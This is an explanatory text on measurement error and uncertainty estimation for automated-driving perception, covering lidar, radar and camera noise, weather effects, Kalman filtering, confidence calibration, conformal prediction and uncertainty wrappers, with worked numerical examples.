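Lidar has the least noise. Rife and Li (2026), in *Characterizing Lidar Range-Measurement Ambiguity due to Multiple Returns*, kept two lidars still and recorded 30 to 50 readings in the same direction. The standard deviation was 2 centimetres on a wall and 0.8 centimetres on a reflective sign. But when the beam hit a window, only three of 30 readings came from the glass, and the others apparently came from the room behind it. Readings through tree branches were up to 2 metres apart, and some pulses produced no reading. A single standard deviation describes such data poorly because the readings cluster around several distances.

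Radar sorts echoes into distance steps. If the true distance can lie anywhere within a step of width *w*, the standard deviation is *w*/√12. Nissov and Alexis (2026), in *On the Characterization and Limits of 4D Radar for Aided Inertial Navigation*, put it at 0.056 metres for a small 77 GHz radar with steps of 0.195 metres. Radar measures direction much less precisely. The same device can separate two objects at the same distance and speed only if they are at least about 29 degrees apart, which is roughly 10 metres sideways at a distance of 20 metres. Radars with more antennas can separate objects that are closer together. *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that radar measures speed only towards or away from the sensor, so sideways movement, such as a driver cutting into a platoon, has to be worked out from several readings.

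A single camera does not measure distance, but its software can estimate distance from an object's apparent size. An error in measuring that size causes a distance error that grows with the square of the distance. For a typical lens, a car 1.8 metres wide might fill 72 pixels at 25 metres and 36 pixels at 50 metres. A mistake of one pixel changes the estimate by about 0.35 metres at 25 metres and 1.4 metres at 50 metres. The same method can also produce a bias. If the software assumes that a car is 5 per cent wider than it is, it will place the car at 21 metres in every image taken from 20 metres away.

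Mounting errors also cause bias. Iqbal, Massoud and Noureldin (2026) calculate in *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* that a camera turned by one degree relative to the lidar shifts objects sideways by 1.75 metres at a distance of 100 metres. Satellite positioning has a similar problem between tall buildings. If a building blocks the direct signal and the receiver picks up a reflection that has travelled 15 metres further, the measured distance to that satellite is 15 metres too long. The error can stay almost the same for many readings while the car waits at a traffic light.

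The error caused by a delay depends on how fast the measured quantity changes. If two cars in a platoon both drive at 25 metres per second, a radar reading of the gap between them is still correct when it is 0.1 seconds old, because the gap has not changed. But a satellite position that the car ahead broadcast 0.1 seconds ago is wrong by 2.5 metres, because the car has moved that far since. Software can correct this error if the message contains a precise time stamp.

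### Rain, fog and dirt

Weather changes the size of sensor errors, so a standard deviation measured on a dry test track may be wrong on the road. In *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023) tested radar, lidar and a camera side by side in a hall with artificial rain and fog. The lidar recorded about 14,000 points on the ground in dry air, 8,000 in rain and 2,000 in dense fog. The radar detected the test car in all conditions, but raindrops caused false echoes up to 5 metres away in light rain and 11 metres in heavy rain. In the darkened hall, where only the car's own lights were on, the camera software often failed to detect the car, even though nearly half of its training images showed night scenes.

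Fog affects lidar far more than radar because of the size of its droplets. According to *FogDrive* (2026), the droplets measure about 1 to 40 micrometres and hardly weaken a 77 GHz radar signal, which has a wavelength of about 4 millimetres. Lidar wavelengths are around a micrometre, so the droplets scatter the light strongly.

The comparison for rain is less clear. *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (2024) calculates that rain weakens radar slightly more than lidar in relative terms, whereas Sezgin and colleagues found that rain degraded lidar more. The calculation covers only losses in the air, but puddles in the hall also deflected the lidar beams, which may partly explain the difference.

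Sensor imprecision is harder to quantify in real weather than in artificial weather. In *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera*, Smith, Dudley and colleagues (2026) observed fixed targets outdoors for about two years. Sensor performance often followed the rain rate or visibility, but water on the sensor windows and on the targets also affected it. The researchers found it difficult to state how severe the weather must be before a sensor becomes untrustworthy. A car therefore cannot determine the right variance from the rain rate alone.

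A system may be able to estimate from its own lidar data how much fog shortens the sensor's range. *Reading the Fog* (Lee, 2026) uses the lidar's echoes from fog, which software normally discards, to calculate how far the sensor can still detect objects. In heavy fog, the result was about 17 to 19 metres, which a car travelling at 25 metres per second covers in roughly 0.7 seconds. This limit matters because a variance describes only the readings that arrive. If the lidar has a range of 18 metres, a lack of echoes from 30 metres away is no evidence that the space there is free.

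### Combining two readings

A joining car may have both a radar and a camera estimate of the distance to the vehicle ahead. Let the radar's standard deviation be 0.5 metres and the camera's 1.0 metre, so the variances are 0.25 and 1.0. The car's software can combine the two readings with a weight *w* for the radar:

combined = *w* × radar + (1 − *w*) × camera

If neither sensor has a bias and their errors are unrelated, the variance of the result is

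*V* = *w*² × 0.25 + (1 − *w*)² × 1.0

The best weight makes *V* as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.5*w* − 2(1 − *w*) = 0, so *w* = 0.8. The variance is then 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20, and the standard deviation is √0.20 ≈ 0.45 metres. With readings of 19.7 metres from the radar and 20.7 from the camera, the combined estimate is 19.9 metres.

The general rule, called *inverse-variance weighting*, is to weight each reading by one divided by its variance. Here these values are 4 for the radar and 1 for the camera, which gives weights of 80 and 20 per cent. The two values add up to 5, which is one divided by the variance of the combined estimate. Pei, Fussell and colleagues (2017), in *An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering*, point out that the rule needs only the variances, so the errors don't have to follow a bell curve.

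Adding the camera reduces the standard deviation only slightly from the radar's 0.5 metres. But a plain average of the two readings would have a standard deviation of 0.56 metres, which is worse than using the radar alone. The weights therefore matter, and they are only as accurate as the variances used to calculate them. If the sensors' errors are related, for example because the same spray affects both, the formula usually understates the uncertainty, and other methods are needed to combine the readings.

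### A bias survives averaging

If the camera overestimates every distance by 1 metre, the combined estimate shifts by 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 metres. The reported standard deviation remains 0.45 metres because its formula contains only the variances, not the readings.

This hardly matters for one pair of readings, but it becomes serious when the car averages many pairs while the distance stays the same. Averaging *n* pairs divides the reported standard deviation by √*n* but leaves the 0.2 metres unchanged.

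| Pairs averaged | Reported standard deviation | Shift due to bias | How often the reported 95% range contains the true distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 m | 0.2 m | 93% |
| 25 | 0.09 m | 0.2 m | 39% |
| 100 | 0.045 m | 0.2 m | 0.6% |

More data improves the estimate slightly but makes its reported accuracy much less reliable. After 100 pairs, the car's estimate is off by about 20 centimetres, while the reported range is only plus or minus 9 centimetres.

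Engineers can measure a bias and subtract it, but Czarnecki and Salay (2018), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, note that some doubt always remains about whether the correction is adequate. Adding this doubt to the camera's variance works for a single reading. When many readings are averaged, however, the calculated doubt would shrink as if it came from new noise each time, although the leftover bias is the same in every reading.

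### The Kalman filter

On the road, the distance changes between readings, so the car cannot simply average them. The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kálmán invented in 1960, solves this by moving the old estimate forward in time before combining it with the new reading. Pei and colleagues present it as inverse-variance weighting in repeated form, with these steps:

1. *Predict.* The last estimate was 19.9 metres with a variance of 0.20. If the car is closing in at 2 metres per second, the distance half a second later should be 18.9 metres. Either vehicle may have braked or accelerated in the meantime, so the filter adds, say, 0.05 to the variance, which makes 0.25.
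2. *Compare.* The radar now measures 18.5 metres, which is 0.4 metres less than predicted. This difference is the *residual*, also called the innovation.
3. *Update.* The prediction and the radar both have a variance of 0.25, so each gets half the weight. The new estimate is 18.7 metres, with a variance of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.35 metres.

The filter then repeats the steps with the next reading. It needs to store only the latest estimate and its variance.

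The 0.05 added in the prediction step keeps the variance from shrinking towards zero. Without it, the filter would eventually give new readings almost no weight, even if the vehicle ahead braked hard. In this example, the standard deviation levels off at about 0.30 metres.

In practice, the filter also has to estimate the speed, and the errors in distance and speed are usually related. *Covariance* measures this relation as the average product of the two errors. Say the distance has a variance of 0.25, the rate at which it grows has a variance of 0.04, and their covariance is 0.06. The positive sign means that when the filter overestimates the distance, it probably overestimates the growth as well. After *t* seconds without a reading, and leaving out any braking or acceleration, the variance of the predicted distance is

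0.25 + 2*t* × 0.06 + *t*² × 0.04

After one second the variance is 0.41 square metres, which gives a standard deviation of 0.64 metres. A filter that ignored the covariance would give 0.54 metres, which understates the uncertainty. Engineers therefore store variances and covariances together in a covariance matrix.

### Comparing predictions with readings

A system can use the residuals to check the assumed variances during operation. If the filter's assumptions are correct, the variance of the residual is the sum of the prediction's variance and the sensor's, here 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. Dividing the squared residual by this sum gives 0.4²/0.50 = 0.32. Over many readings, this ratio should average 1, or 3 if the sensor measures three quantities at once.

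A single value is weak evidence, so *Real-time Estimator of Actuator Control and Health (REACH)* (2026), a paper on a swimming robot, averages the values over a window of time. A high average means that the errors are larger than the filter assumes, and a low average means that the assumed variances are too large. For example, if the radar's true standard deviation in rain were 1.0 metre instead of 0.5, the expected value in the step above would be 1.25/0.50 = 2.5.

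A constant bias can pass this test. If a radar is the only sensor and every reading is 1 metre too long, the filter's prediction will soon be 1 metre too long as well, and the residuals will look normal. A bias that grows slowly, perhaps as the sensor warms up, is also hard to detect because the filter's predictions drift along with it.

Gurung, Sathananthan and Pokhrel (2026), in *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals*, simulate a mobile phone network tracking a drone. The residual check averaged 0.55 instead of the expected 3, which suggested that the filter was too cautious. The check against the drone's true position averaged 23.3 instead of the expected 4, so the squared errors were almost six times as large as the filter reported. One cause was a bias of about 8 metres in the measured signal path, against a scatter of only 2.3 metres. Changing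 the assumed sensor variance could not fix both figures, because a larger value would have made the filter look even more cautious in the residual check. The check that revealed the problem requires the true position, which a car on the road does not have.

A second sensor can help reveal a bias. If the camera reads 1 metre too long and the radar is correct, the average difference between their readings will approach 1 metre. After 100 pairs of readings, random noise accounts for only about 0.11 metres of that difference, so the bias is obvious. But the difference does not show which sensor is wrong, and it cannot reveal a bias that both sensors share equally.

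Discarding outliers can also distort the check. Many filters reject readings that lie too far from the prediction, and *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) shows that this makes the remaining residuals look too small. If a correctly tuned filter rejects everything beyond two standard deviations, the average for a single quantity falls from 1 to about 0.77. In a platoon, the rejected reading may also be the sudden jump in radar distance caused by a driver steering into the gap, and discarding it would delay the alarm.

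### Errors that cannot be subtracted

All of these calculations require a quantity, such as distance or speed, for which the reading minus the true value is a number. If a learned component labels a cyclist as a traffic sign, the two labels can't be subtracted or averaged. Some learned models output a variance, but only for quantities such as an object's position. For labels, Czarnecki and Salay describe uncertainty as a probability for each possible state of the world.

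A wrong label can still make the numerical estimate wrong. The radar may measure the distance to the cyclist to within a few centimetres, while the filter, using the label "sign", predicts that the object will never move. The residuals will remain small while the cyclist waits at the roadside, so the mistake may become visible only once the cyclist sets off and the residuals grow.

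## Can a learned perception model report its own uncertainty?

Many learned perception models output a number that looks like a measure of certainty. When the joining car's camera software labels a dark patch in the gap "shadow", it may attach a confidence score of 0.94. The way this score is calculated does not guarantee that the label has a 94 per cent chance of being right.

### How a classifier produces its score

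A classifier computes a raw value for each label. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each value and divides each result by their total, so that the scores add up to 1. Raw values of 4 for "shadow", 1 for "car" and 0 for "motorcycle" give scores of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. A second classifier whose raw values were always twice as large would give "shadow" a score of 0.997. The two classifiers would choose the same label for every image and make the same mistakes, so at most one of them can have scores that match how often it is right.

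Training tends to push the scores too high. It rewards a high score for the correct label, so larger raw values keep reducing the training loss even after a network labels nearly all its training images correctly. Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues (2020) report in *A Comparison of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches in Deep Learning Components* that softmax scores very often lead to confident wrong predictions, especially on data that differ from the training data.

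A further problem is that object detectors score only the boxes they draw around objects, so an object without a box has no score. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, tested a camera detector on driving images and found that 11 to 18 per cent of objects had no matching box, even when they kept boxes with scores as low as 0.001. If the joining car's software treats a gap without boxes as free, it has no score for that conclusion.

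Researchers have developed several methods to obtain better estimates from a model.

| Method | What it computes | Extra cost at run time | Uncertainty it is meant to capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | A corrected score | Almost none | Overall error rate, without separating the kinds |
| Predicted variance | A spread for each coordinate | Almost none | Aleatory |
| Ensemble | The average and disagreement of several networks | About one run per network | Epistemic, and aleatory through each network's own output |
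| Monte Carlo dropout | The same for random variants of one network | Several runs, less if they run in parallel | Mainly epistemic |
| Evidential network | An amount of evidence for each label | Almost none | Both |
| Conformal prediction | A range, or a set of possible labels | Almost none | Total error, whatever its cause |

### Recalibration

Temperature scaling divides all raw values by one number, the temperature, before applying softmax. Engineers choose the temperature using labelled images held out of training. A temperature of 2 would lower the score for "shadow" from 0.94 to 0.74 without changing the predicted label. Isotonic regression is more flexible. It replaces each score with the share of correct predictions observed near that score, and never assigns a lower probability to a higher score.

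Researchers measure calibration by grouping boxes by score and comparing the average score in each group with the share of boxes that contain a real object. Suppose 100 boxes score about 0.9 and 70 are real, while another 100 score about 0.5 and 45 are real. The differences are 20 and 5 percentage points, so the calibration error is their average, 12.5 percentage points.

Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, measured this error for a camera detector and a lidar detector on street scenes. Fitting a separate isotonic regression for each type of object reduced it from 8.6 to 3.0 points for the camera and from 15.5 to 1.9 for the lidar. Fitting one for all types reduced it only to 7.5 and 9.9 points. A correction that suits cars, which are common, may not suit rarer objects, and the researchers gave every type equal weight in the error.

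Recalibration corrects confidence scores only on average. For example, isotonic regression assigns the same probability to two bounding boxes of the same type with equal scores, even if one comes from a sharp image and the other from fog.

### Predicted variances

A network can output a variance next to each estimated position or size. During training, it minimises

error²/(2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

where σ is the standard deviation that the network outputs. If a position is 0.5 metres off, this expression is about 10.2 for σ = 0.1 metres, −0.2 for σ = 0.5 metres and 0.7 for σ = 2 metres. It is lowest when σ equals the actual error. Over many images, the network therefore learns to output the typical size of the error for images of that kind, such as those of distant or half-hidden cars.

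Beemelmanns and colleagues compared the resulting ranges with the true positions. For the camera, the share of objects whose true position fell inside the range differed from the intended share by 4.4 percentage points on average. Recalibrating for each type of object reduced this difference to 1.7 points. The comparison covers only objects that the detector found.

The variance represents the kind of noise present in the training data. Arnez and colleagues warn that it can be wrong for noisier images, which is a problem when a car drives into dense fog and its model was trained only on clearer images.

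### Ensembles and dropout

An ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. Suppose five networks estimate how likely the gap is to be free. If all five output 0.5, the image is probably ambiguous, which is aleatory uncertainty. If some output 0.95 and others 0.05, the average may also be near 0.5, but the disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine the answer, which is epistemic uncertainty.

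Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble with a single network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, and this method keeps it active during operation. The software runs the same image through the network several times and compares the results. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (Müller, Rögelein and Stache, 2026) used 5 to 20 runs per image.

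In *GroupEnsemble*, Yang, Popović and colleagues (2026) measured how much time and storage uncertainty estimation adds to a camera detector. They gave every method the same image features and varied only the later part of the network. A single run of that part took 10.7 milliseconds, and five dropout variants in parallel took 18.4 milliseconds. An ensemble of five separately trained versions, run one after another, took 53.4 milliseconds and more than doubled the number of stored parameters. On clear street images, the calibration error was 11.8 points for a single network, 10.9 with dropout and 9.8 for the ensemble.

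Beemelmanns and colleagues found that neither dropout nor an ensemble improved their camera detector's calibration. The calibration error was 8.6 points without any correction, 9.5 with dropout and 9.1 with an ensemble of six networks. They blame the step that merges the networks' boxes, because it often combined neighbouring objects, such as traffic cones in a row, into one.

Yang and colleagues' results confirm that the method of merging boxes affects calibration. They also tested a substitute for an ensemble that needs less computation, which produces several sets of boxes in one run. When they averaged the scores of merged boxes, the calibration error rose to 14.1 points, worse than for a single network. When they took the highest score and lowered it if few of the sets contained the object, the error fell to 10.4 points. Beemelmanns and colleagues averaged the scores, which may explain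 part of the difference, although other merging methods did not help them either. Engineers therefore need to test an ensemble on their own detector and objects before accepting the extra computing time.

### Evidential networks

An evidential network outputs an amount of evidence for each label instead of a score. In the usual form, with *K* labels and evidence *e* for each, the total *S* is *K* plus the sum of all the evidence. The probability of a label is (*e* + 1)/*S*, and the uncertainty is *K*/*S*.

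Suppose the labels are "free" and "occupied". With evidence of 8 for "free" and 0 for "occupied", the probability of "free" is 0.9 and the uncertainty is 0.2. With evidence of 89 and 9, the probability is still 0.9, but the uncertainty is 0.02. The network can therefore distinguish a weakly supported 0.9 from a strongly supported one in a single run.

This approach requires a special training objective, as Müller and colleagues note. It also faces a difficulty in principle, because training labels record whether a gap was free but not how much evidence an image contained. The amount of evidence the model outputs therefore depends partly on the chosen objective, and engineers have to test whether it decreases for unfamiliar images.

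### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction adds a guarantee to the output of any model. In the "split" version, engineers divide their labelled data into one part for training and another for calibration. For the distance to the vehicle ahead, the procedure could look like this:

1. Run the trained model on nine calibration cases and sort the errors. Say they are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.6 metres.
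2. Choose how often the range should contain the true distance, for example 80 per cent. Multiply this by the number of cases plus one, and round up if necessary: 0.8 × 10 = 8.
3. Take the eighth smallest error, which is 0.9 metres.
4. Add and subtract this value from each new estimate. If the model estimates 20 metres, the range is 19.1 to 20.9 metres.

This works because, if the new case comes from the same conditions as the other nine, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the sorted list. In eight of those places, the error is no larger than 0.9 metres.

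Nine cases are too few for a 95 per cent range. Step 2 would give 9.5, which rounds up to 10, but there are only nine errors, so the range would be infinite. Engineers need at least 19 cases for that level.

For labels, the procedure returns a set such as "shadow or car", and a larger set indicates more uncertainty.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) state in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that the range or set contains the true value with at least the chosen probability if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. This guarantee holds for any model and any pattern of errors, but a poor model gets wide ranges.

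Basic conformal prediction gives every object a range of the same width. Engineers can give harder objects wider ranges by dividing each calibration error by the model's predicted standard deviation, then multiplying the resulting range by the standard deviation predicted for the new object. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) compares both versions on three collections of driving images. On one of them, CODA, scaling raised the overlap between the widened box and the true one from 45 to 51 per cent but lowered coverage from 72 to 70 per cent.

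These coverage figures look low because a box has four coordinates. A 90 per cent range for each one guarantees only 60 per cent coverage for the whole box, since each coordinate may fall outside its range in up to 10 per cent of cases. Guaranteeing 90 per cent coverage for the box requires a 97.5 per cent range for each coordinate.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The chosen probability is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases. A single small calibration set can give much lower coverage, as Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*. In the example with nine cases, about one calibration set in five would produce ranges that contain the true distance less than 70 per cent of the time. With 999 cases, coverage would nearly always lie between 77 and 83 per cent.

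Coverage is also an average over conditions, so it can be far too low in fog even when it is right overall. Taylor and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a related method, conformal risk control, which limits the average share of missed objects. They looked for the highest score threshold that would keep this share below 20 per cent, with a small safety margin. With 100 calibration images, for instance, the detector may miss at most 19.2 per cent of the objects in them. When they used a single threshold for all weather, the detector missed 25 per cent of objects in fog.

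Separate thresholds for each kind of weather kept the share below 20 per cent in every condition, but the car then has to detect which weather it is in. The researchers' camera-based weather estimators could not reliably detect fog, though the lidar echoes that Lee used to measure visibility might help. Separate calibration also leaves fewer cases for each condition. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (Dewolf, 2024) therefore examines a compromise that groups similar categories.

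No version covers each object. If the model doesn't detect a motorcycle, it has no position to put a range around, and if it does detect one, the range may still be wrong.

Finally, the guarantee no longer holds when conditions change. If fog doubled all nine errors in the example, only four of them would still be within 0.9 metres. On real images, a threshold that Taylor and colleagues set on clear days missed 28 to 36 per cent of objects at night. Recalibrating with night images brought the share of missed objects back to 20 per cent, but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. With that many false alarms, a car that stays in its lane whenever it detects something in the gap might hardly ever join a platoon.

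### Tests on changed data

Methods other than conformal prediction have the same problem. Ovadia and colleagues (2019) compared several methods on data increasingly different from the training data, and every method's uncertainty estimates got worse. Arnez and colleagues cite this study for the finding that ensembles performed better than the alternatives.

Tests from 2026 show the same pattern in object detection. Yang and colleagues added synthetic fog with a visibility of 150 metres to street images. Beemelmanns and colleagues fitted the recalibration to undisturbed data, then applied ten kinds of artificial disturbance, each at three strengths, to camera and lidar data.

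| Test | Estimate | Calibration error, normal data | Calibration error, changed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, camera (Yang and colleagues) | Single network | 11.8 | 17.1 |
| | Dropout | 10.9 | 14.6 |
| | Ensemble | 9.8 | 12.1 |
| Disturbances, camera (Beemelmanns and colleagues) | Uncorrected | 8.6 | 13.0 |
| | Recalibrated for each object type | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Disturbances, lidar (Beemelmanns and colleagues) | Uncorrected | 15.5 | 22.5 |
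| | Recalibrated for each object type | 1.9 | 7.1 |

Recalibration still reduced the error after the change, but the error that remained was larger than before it, by a factor of about two and a half for the camera and almost four for the lidar. An engineer who had measured only the 1.9 points would have greatly overestimated the lidar's reliability.

Beemelmanns and colleagues tried to fix this by adjusting the correction according to how closely the model's internal features for an object resemble those from the training data. On the disturbed data, the camera's error fell only from 7.4 to 7.2 points. The adjustment helped more when they calibrated in Boston and tested in Singapore, where the error fell from 5.1 to 3.6 points.

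A detector can be well calibrated in fog and still detect objects poorly. In Yang and colleagues' test, the ensemble's calibration error rose by only 2.3 points in fog, but its detection accuracy on a standard scale fell from 38.8 to 26.4. The calibration error does not account for missed objects.

Müller and colleagues found a similar mismatch with dropout and two related methods. They tested the methods on images ranging from unusual weather to cartoons and tattoos. As the images became stranger, accuracy dropped sharply, but the uncertainty estimates rose only slightly. A car that drives cautiously only when its estimated uncertainty is high could therefore react too late.

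### Should the estimate come from inside the model?

Some researchers believe that a model's own estimates can support safety decisions once engineers have calibrated them. Their best argument is that the model processes the individual image, so it can output a larger variance for a half-hidden motorcycle than for a fully visible one. The narrower ranges in the tests by Ries and colleagues show that this information is useful. Manchingal (2025) goes further in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, proposing networks that can assign belief to a set of labels, such as "shadow or car", without dividing it between them. In Manchingal's experiments, mostly on general image collections, this improved detection of unfamiliar images.

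Other researchers want the uncertainty estimate to come from outside the model, for example from an uncertainty wrapper. The model's label and its own estimate both depend on the same training data, so a gap in that data can make both unreliable. An outside estimator can also use information that the model never receives, such as data from a rain sensor or the car's position on a map.

Estimating uncertainty with a separate model is not enough, however. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues note that a second network trained to predict the first one's errors has no statistical guarantee either. Taylor and colleagues built a similar model that uses the detector's outputs to calculate how likely each box is to contain an object. On images from the same collection as its training data, the average calibration error was only 0.11 points, although this is easier to achieve when most candidate boxes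 are obvious false alarms. On foggy images from another collection, 17 per cent of the boxes rated about 9 per cent likely to contain an object did contain one. Software that relied on the 9 per cent estimate would discard such boxes too readily.

Both kinds of estimate therefore need labelled data from the conditions in which the car will use them, and engineers can combine the two. Taylor and colleagues use the detector's own scores to rank the boxes and a weather label from outside the detector to set the minimum score. Missed objects require outside data, because only a comparison with labelled images can show how often a detector overlooks a motorcycle in fog.

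## Can uncertainty be estimated from outside the model?

A car can measure rain, darkness and its own position without using the model that reads traffic signs. Engineers can therefore record how often the model is wrong under different conditions and let the car look up the matching error rate while driving. This is the idea behind the uncertainty wrapper, which Kläs and Sembach developed as part of the CrESt project and presented in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (2019).

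The wrapper leaves the learned component's output unchanged and adds an upper limit on the probability that this output is wrong. Because it treats the component as a black box, engineers can use it with any model, including one whose supplier keeps the details secret.

The usual example is the sign reader that gives the joining car the current speed limit. If it outputs "speed limit 50", the wrapper might add an estimate that fewer than 0.2 per cent of such outputs are wrong.

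### Model fit, input quality and scope

Kläs and Vollmer (2018) divided the errors of learned components by cause, and the wrapper follows their division:

- *Model fit* covers errors that remain even under good conditions. A sign reader may confuse 30 and 80 on a clear day because its network is too small or its training images were too few.
- *Input quality* covers the additional errors that come from poor input, for example in rain, against low sun or through a dirty lens.
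- *Scope compliance* covers use outside the target application scope, such as a reader for German signs in New York.

Engineers can measure model fit with an ordinary test. For input quality, they also need to know how the error rate changes with the conditions. They need to check scope during operation, because test results from Germany are weak evidence of how well the reader performs elsewhere.

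A model's own score can easily miss a scope problem. A sign in New York that shows 50 means 50 miles per hour, or about 80 kilometres per hour. The network may read the digits correctly and give them a high score, but a car designed for limits in kilometres per hour will still use the wrong limit. The car's GPS position would reveal the mistake.

### How the wrapper finds an error rate

Building and using a wrapper for the sign reader takes these steps:

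1. Engineers choose *quality factors*, meaning measurable conditions that may affect the reader, such as rainfall and brightness. They collect images for which they know these values and the correct sign. If they have too few images of bad conditions, they can add artificial rain or dirt.
2. They run the reader on the images and record whether each output is right.
3. An algorithm builds a decision tree. It repeatedly splits the images at the value that best separates right outputs from wrong ones, for example at 3 millimetres of rain per hour.
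4. Engineers sort new images, the calibration data, into the finished tree and count the errors in each final group.
5. They calculate an upper limit on each group's error rate.
6. In operation, the car measures the quality factors, follows the tree to a group and looks up the limit. A separate part of the wrapper checks the scope.

Step 4 needs new images because the algorithm chose the splits that looked best on the old ones, and they looked best partly by chance. The calibration data must also exclude images the reader was trained on, because it makes unusually few mistakes on them.

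Decision trees are less powerful than some other methods, but engineers can read them. A safety expert can check that the error rate rises with rainfall and question any group in which it falls as rainfall increases.

### From an error count to an upper limit

A group without errors in the calibration data does not have an error rate of zero. Let *p* be the group's true error rate and *n* the number of calibration cases. If the cases are independent, the probability that all *n* outputs are right is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper limit at 99.9 per cent confidence is the error rate at which this would happen only once in 1,000 attempts:

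(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.001, so *p* = 1 − 0.001^(1/*n*)

For 3,000 cases, *p* is about 0.0023 (0.23 per cent). At any higher error rate, the chance of 3,000 error-free outputs would have been less than 1 in 1,000.

The same reasoning works when some outputs are wrong. Lu (2020), in *Estimating Instrument Performance*, describes the general form, known as the exact or Clopper–Pearson bound. For 3,000 cases and 99.9 per cent confidence, it gives these limits:

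| Errors in 3,000 cases | Observed error rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.23% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.31% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.43% |
| 10 | 0.33% | 0.80% |

The confidence level applies to the calibration, not to an individual sign. Scholz (2007) explains that such a bound covers the true value with at least the chosen probability, so at most one calibration set in 1,000 would produce a limit that is too low. Conformal prediction's guarantee, by contrast, holds only on average over calibration sets.

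This guarantee applies to each group separately. In a tree with 100 groups, the chance that at least one limit is too low can reach almost 10 per cent. Raising the confidence to 99.99 per cent reduces this chance to about 1 per cent but also raises the limits, for example from 0.23 to 0.31 per cent for a group of 3,000 cases with no errors.

Very low error rates need enormous amounts of data. To show in this way that the error rate is below one in a million, engineers need

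*n* = ln(0.001) / ln(1 − 0.000001) ≈ 6.9 million

error-free cases. If a test car passes 100 signs an hour, collecting them takes 69,000 hours, or almost eight years of non-stop driving. A single error raises the requirement to 9.2 million cases. These numbers apply to one group, and a tree with eight levels of splits can have 256.

Engineers therefore cannot make the groups as small as they like. With 6,000 error-free cases in one group, the limit is 0.12 per cent. If they divide the same cases evenly among 20 groups, the limit for each group rises to 2.3 per cent because it has only 300 cases.

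### Adding the scope check

Let *s* be the probability that the car is outside the target application scope, and *q* the upper limit on the error rate inside it. The probability that the output is right is then at least

(1 − *s*)(1 − *q*) + *s* × (probability of a right output outside the scope)

Nobody can collect a representative sample of everything outside the scope. Kläs and Sembach therefore make the worst-case assumption that outputs there are never right, which removes the last term. The upper limit on the total uncertainty is

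*u* = 1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *q*)

Suppose the car is near the German border on a dry day, and its GPS reading leaves a 10 per cent chance that it has already crossed. With *q* = 0.2 per cent, the total uncertainty is 1 − 0.9 × 0.998, or about 10.2 per cent. Nearly all of it comes from doubt about the car's position rather than from the quality of the image.

Kläs and Jöckel's CrESt poster, *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, illustrates the method with three cases. The speed-limit reader outputs "speed limit 50" in all three, and the poster gives 99.99 per cent as an example of a confidence level.

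| Case | Position | Rain | Upper limit on uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | New York | None | 100% |
| B | Mannheim, Germany | None | 0.2% |
| C | Mannheim, Germany | 7 mm per hour | 1.7% |

In case A, *s* is 1, so the total is 100 per cent however clear the image is. The reader may still be right, but the wrapper gives no assurance that it is. In cases B and C, the car is inside the scope and only the weather differs. A limit of 0.2 per cent at this confidence requires at least 4,601 calibration cases in dry weather, and more if the reader makes any mistakes.

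Without the wrapper, the car would have to use one error rate for all weather. An average would be too low for rain, while using 1.7 per cent everywhere would make the car rely too little on the reader on dry days.

Checking only the GPS position cannot detect every scope problem. For example, a car in Mannheim may meet a newly introduced sign that is missing from the training data. *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2023) proposes a value for *s* based on how much recent images differ from the training images.

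### Comparisons with other estimates

In 2021, Jöckel and Kläs compared wrappers with ensembles of networks. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) reports that the wrapper was especially useful under poor conditions, such as a shortage of training data. This is plausible, because training on too few images can make a model both wrong and overconfident, and counting its errors on new images reveals the problem.

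The wrapper's developers later compared it with conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels instead of an error probability for one label. *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) reports that the wrapper's estimates were the most reliable for single labels, a task for which conformal prediction was not designed. For sets of labels, a combination of the two methods adapted best to individual cases and came closest to the intended coverage under different conditions. The car's planner needs the error probability if it accepts only one speed limit, but it can use a set if it can plan for "30 or 80".

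### Sudden jumps between groups

A tree's sharp boundaries can make uncertainty estimates jump. In an example from Gerber and colleagues, the uncertainty is 16 per cent for a pedestrian 11.450 metres away and 43 per cent for one a millimetre further away. Each figure can be correct as an average for its group, but slight noise in a car's distance estimate could make its uncertainty estimate switch back and forth between them.

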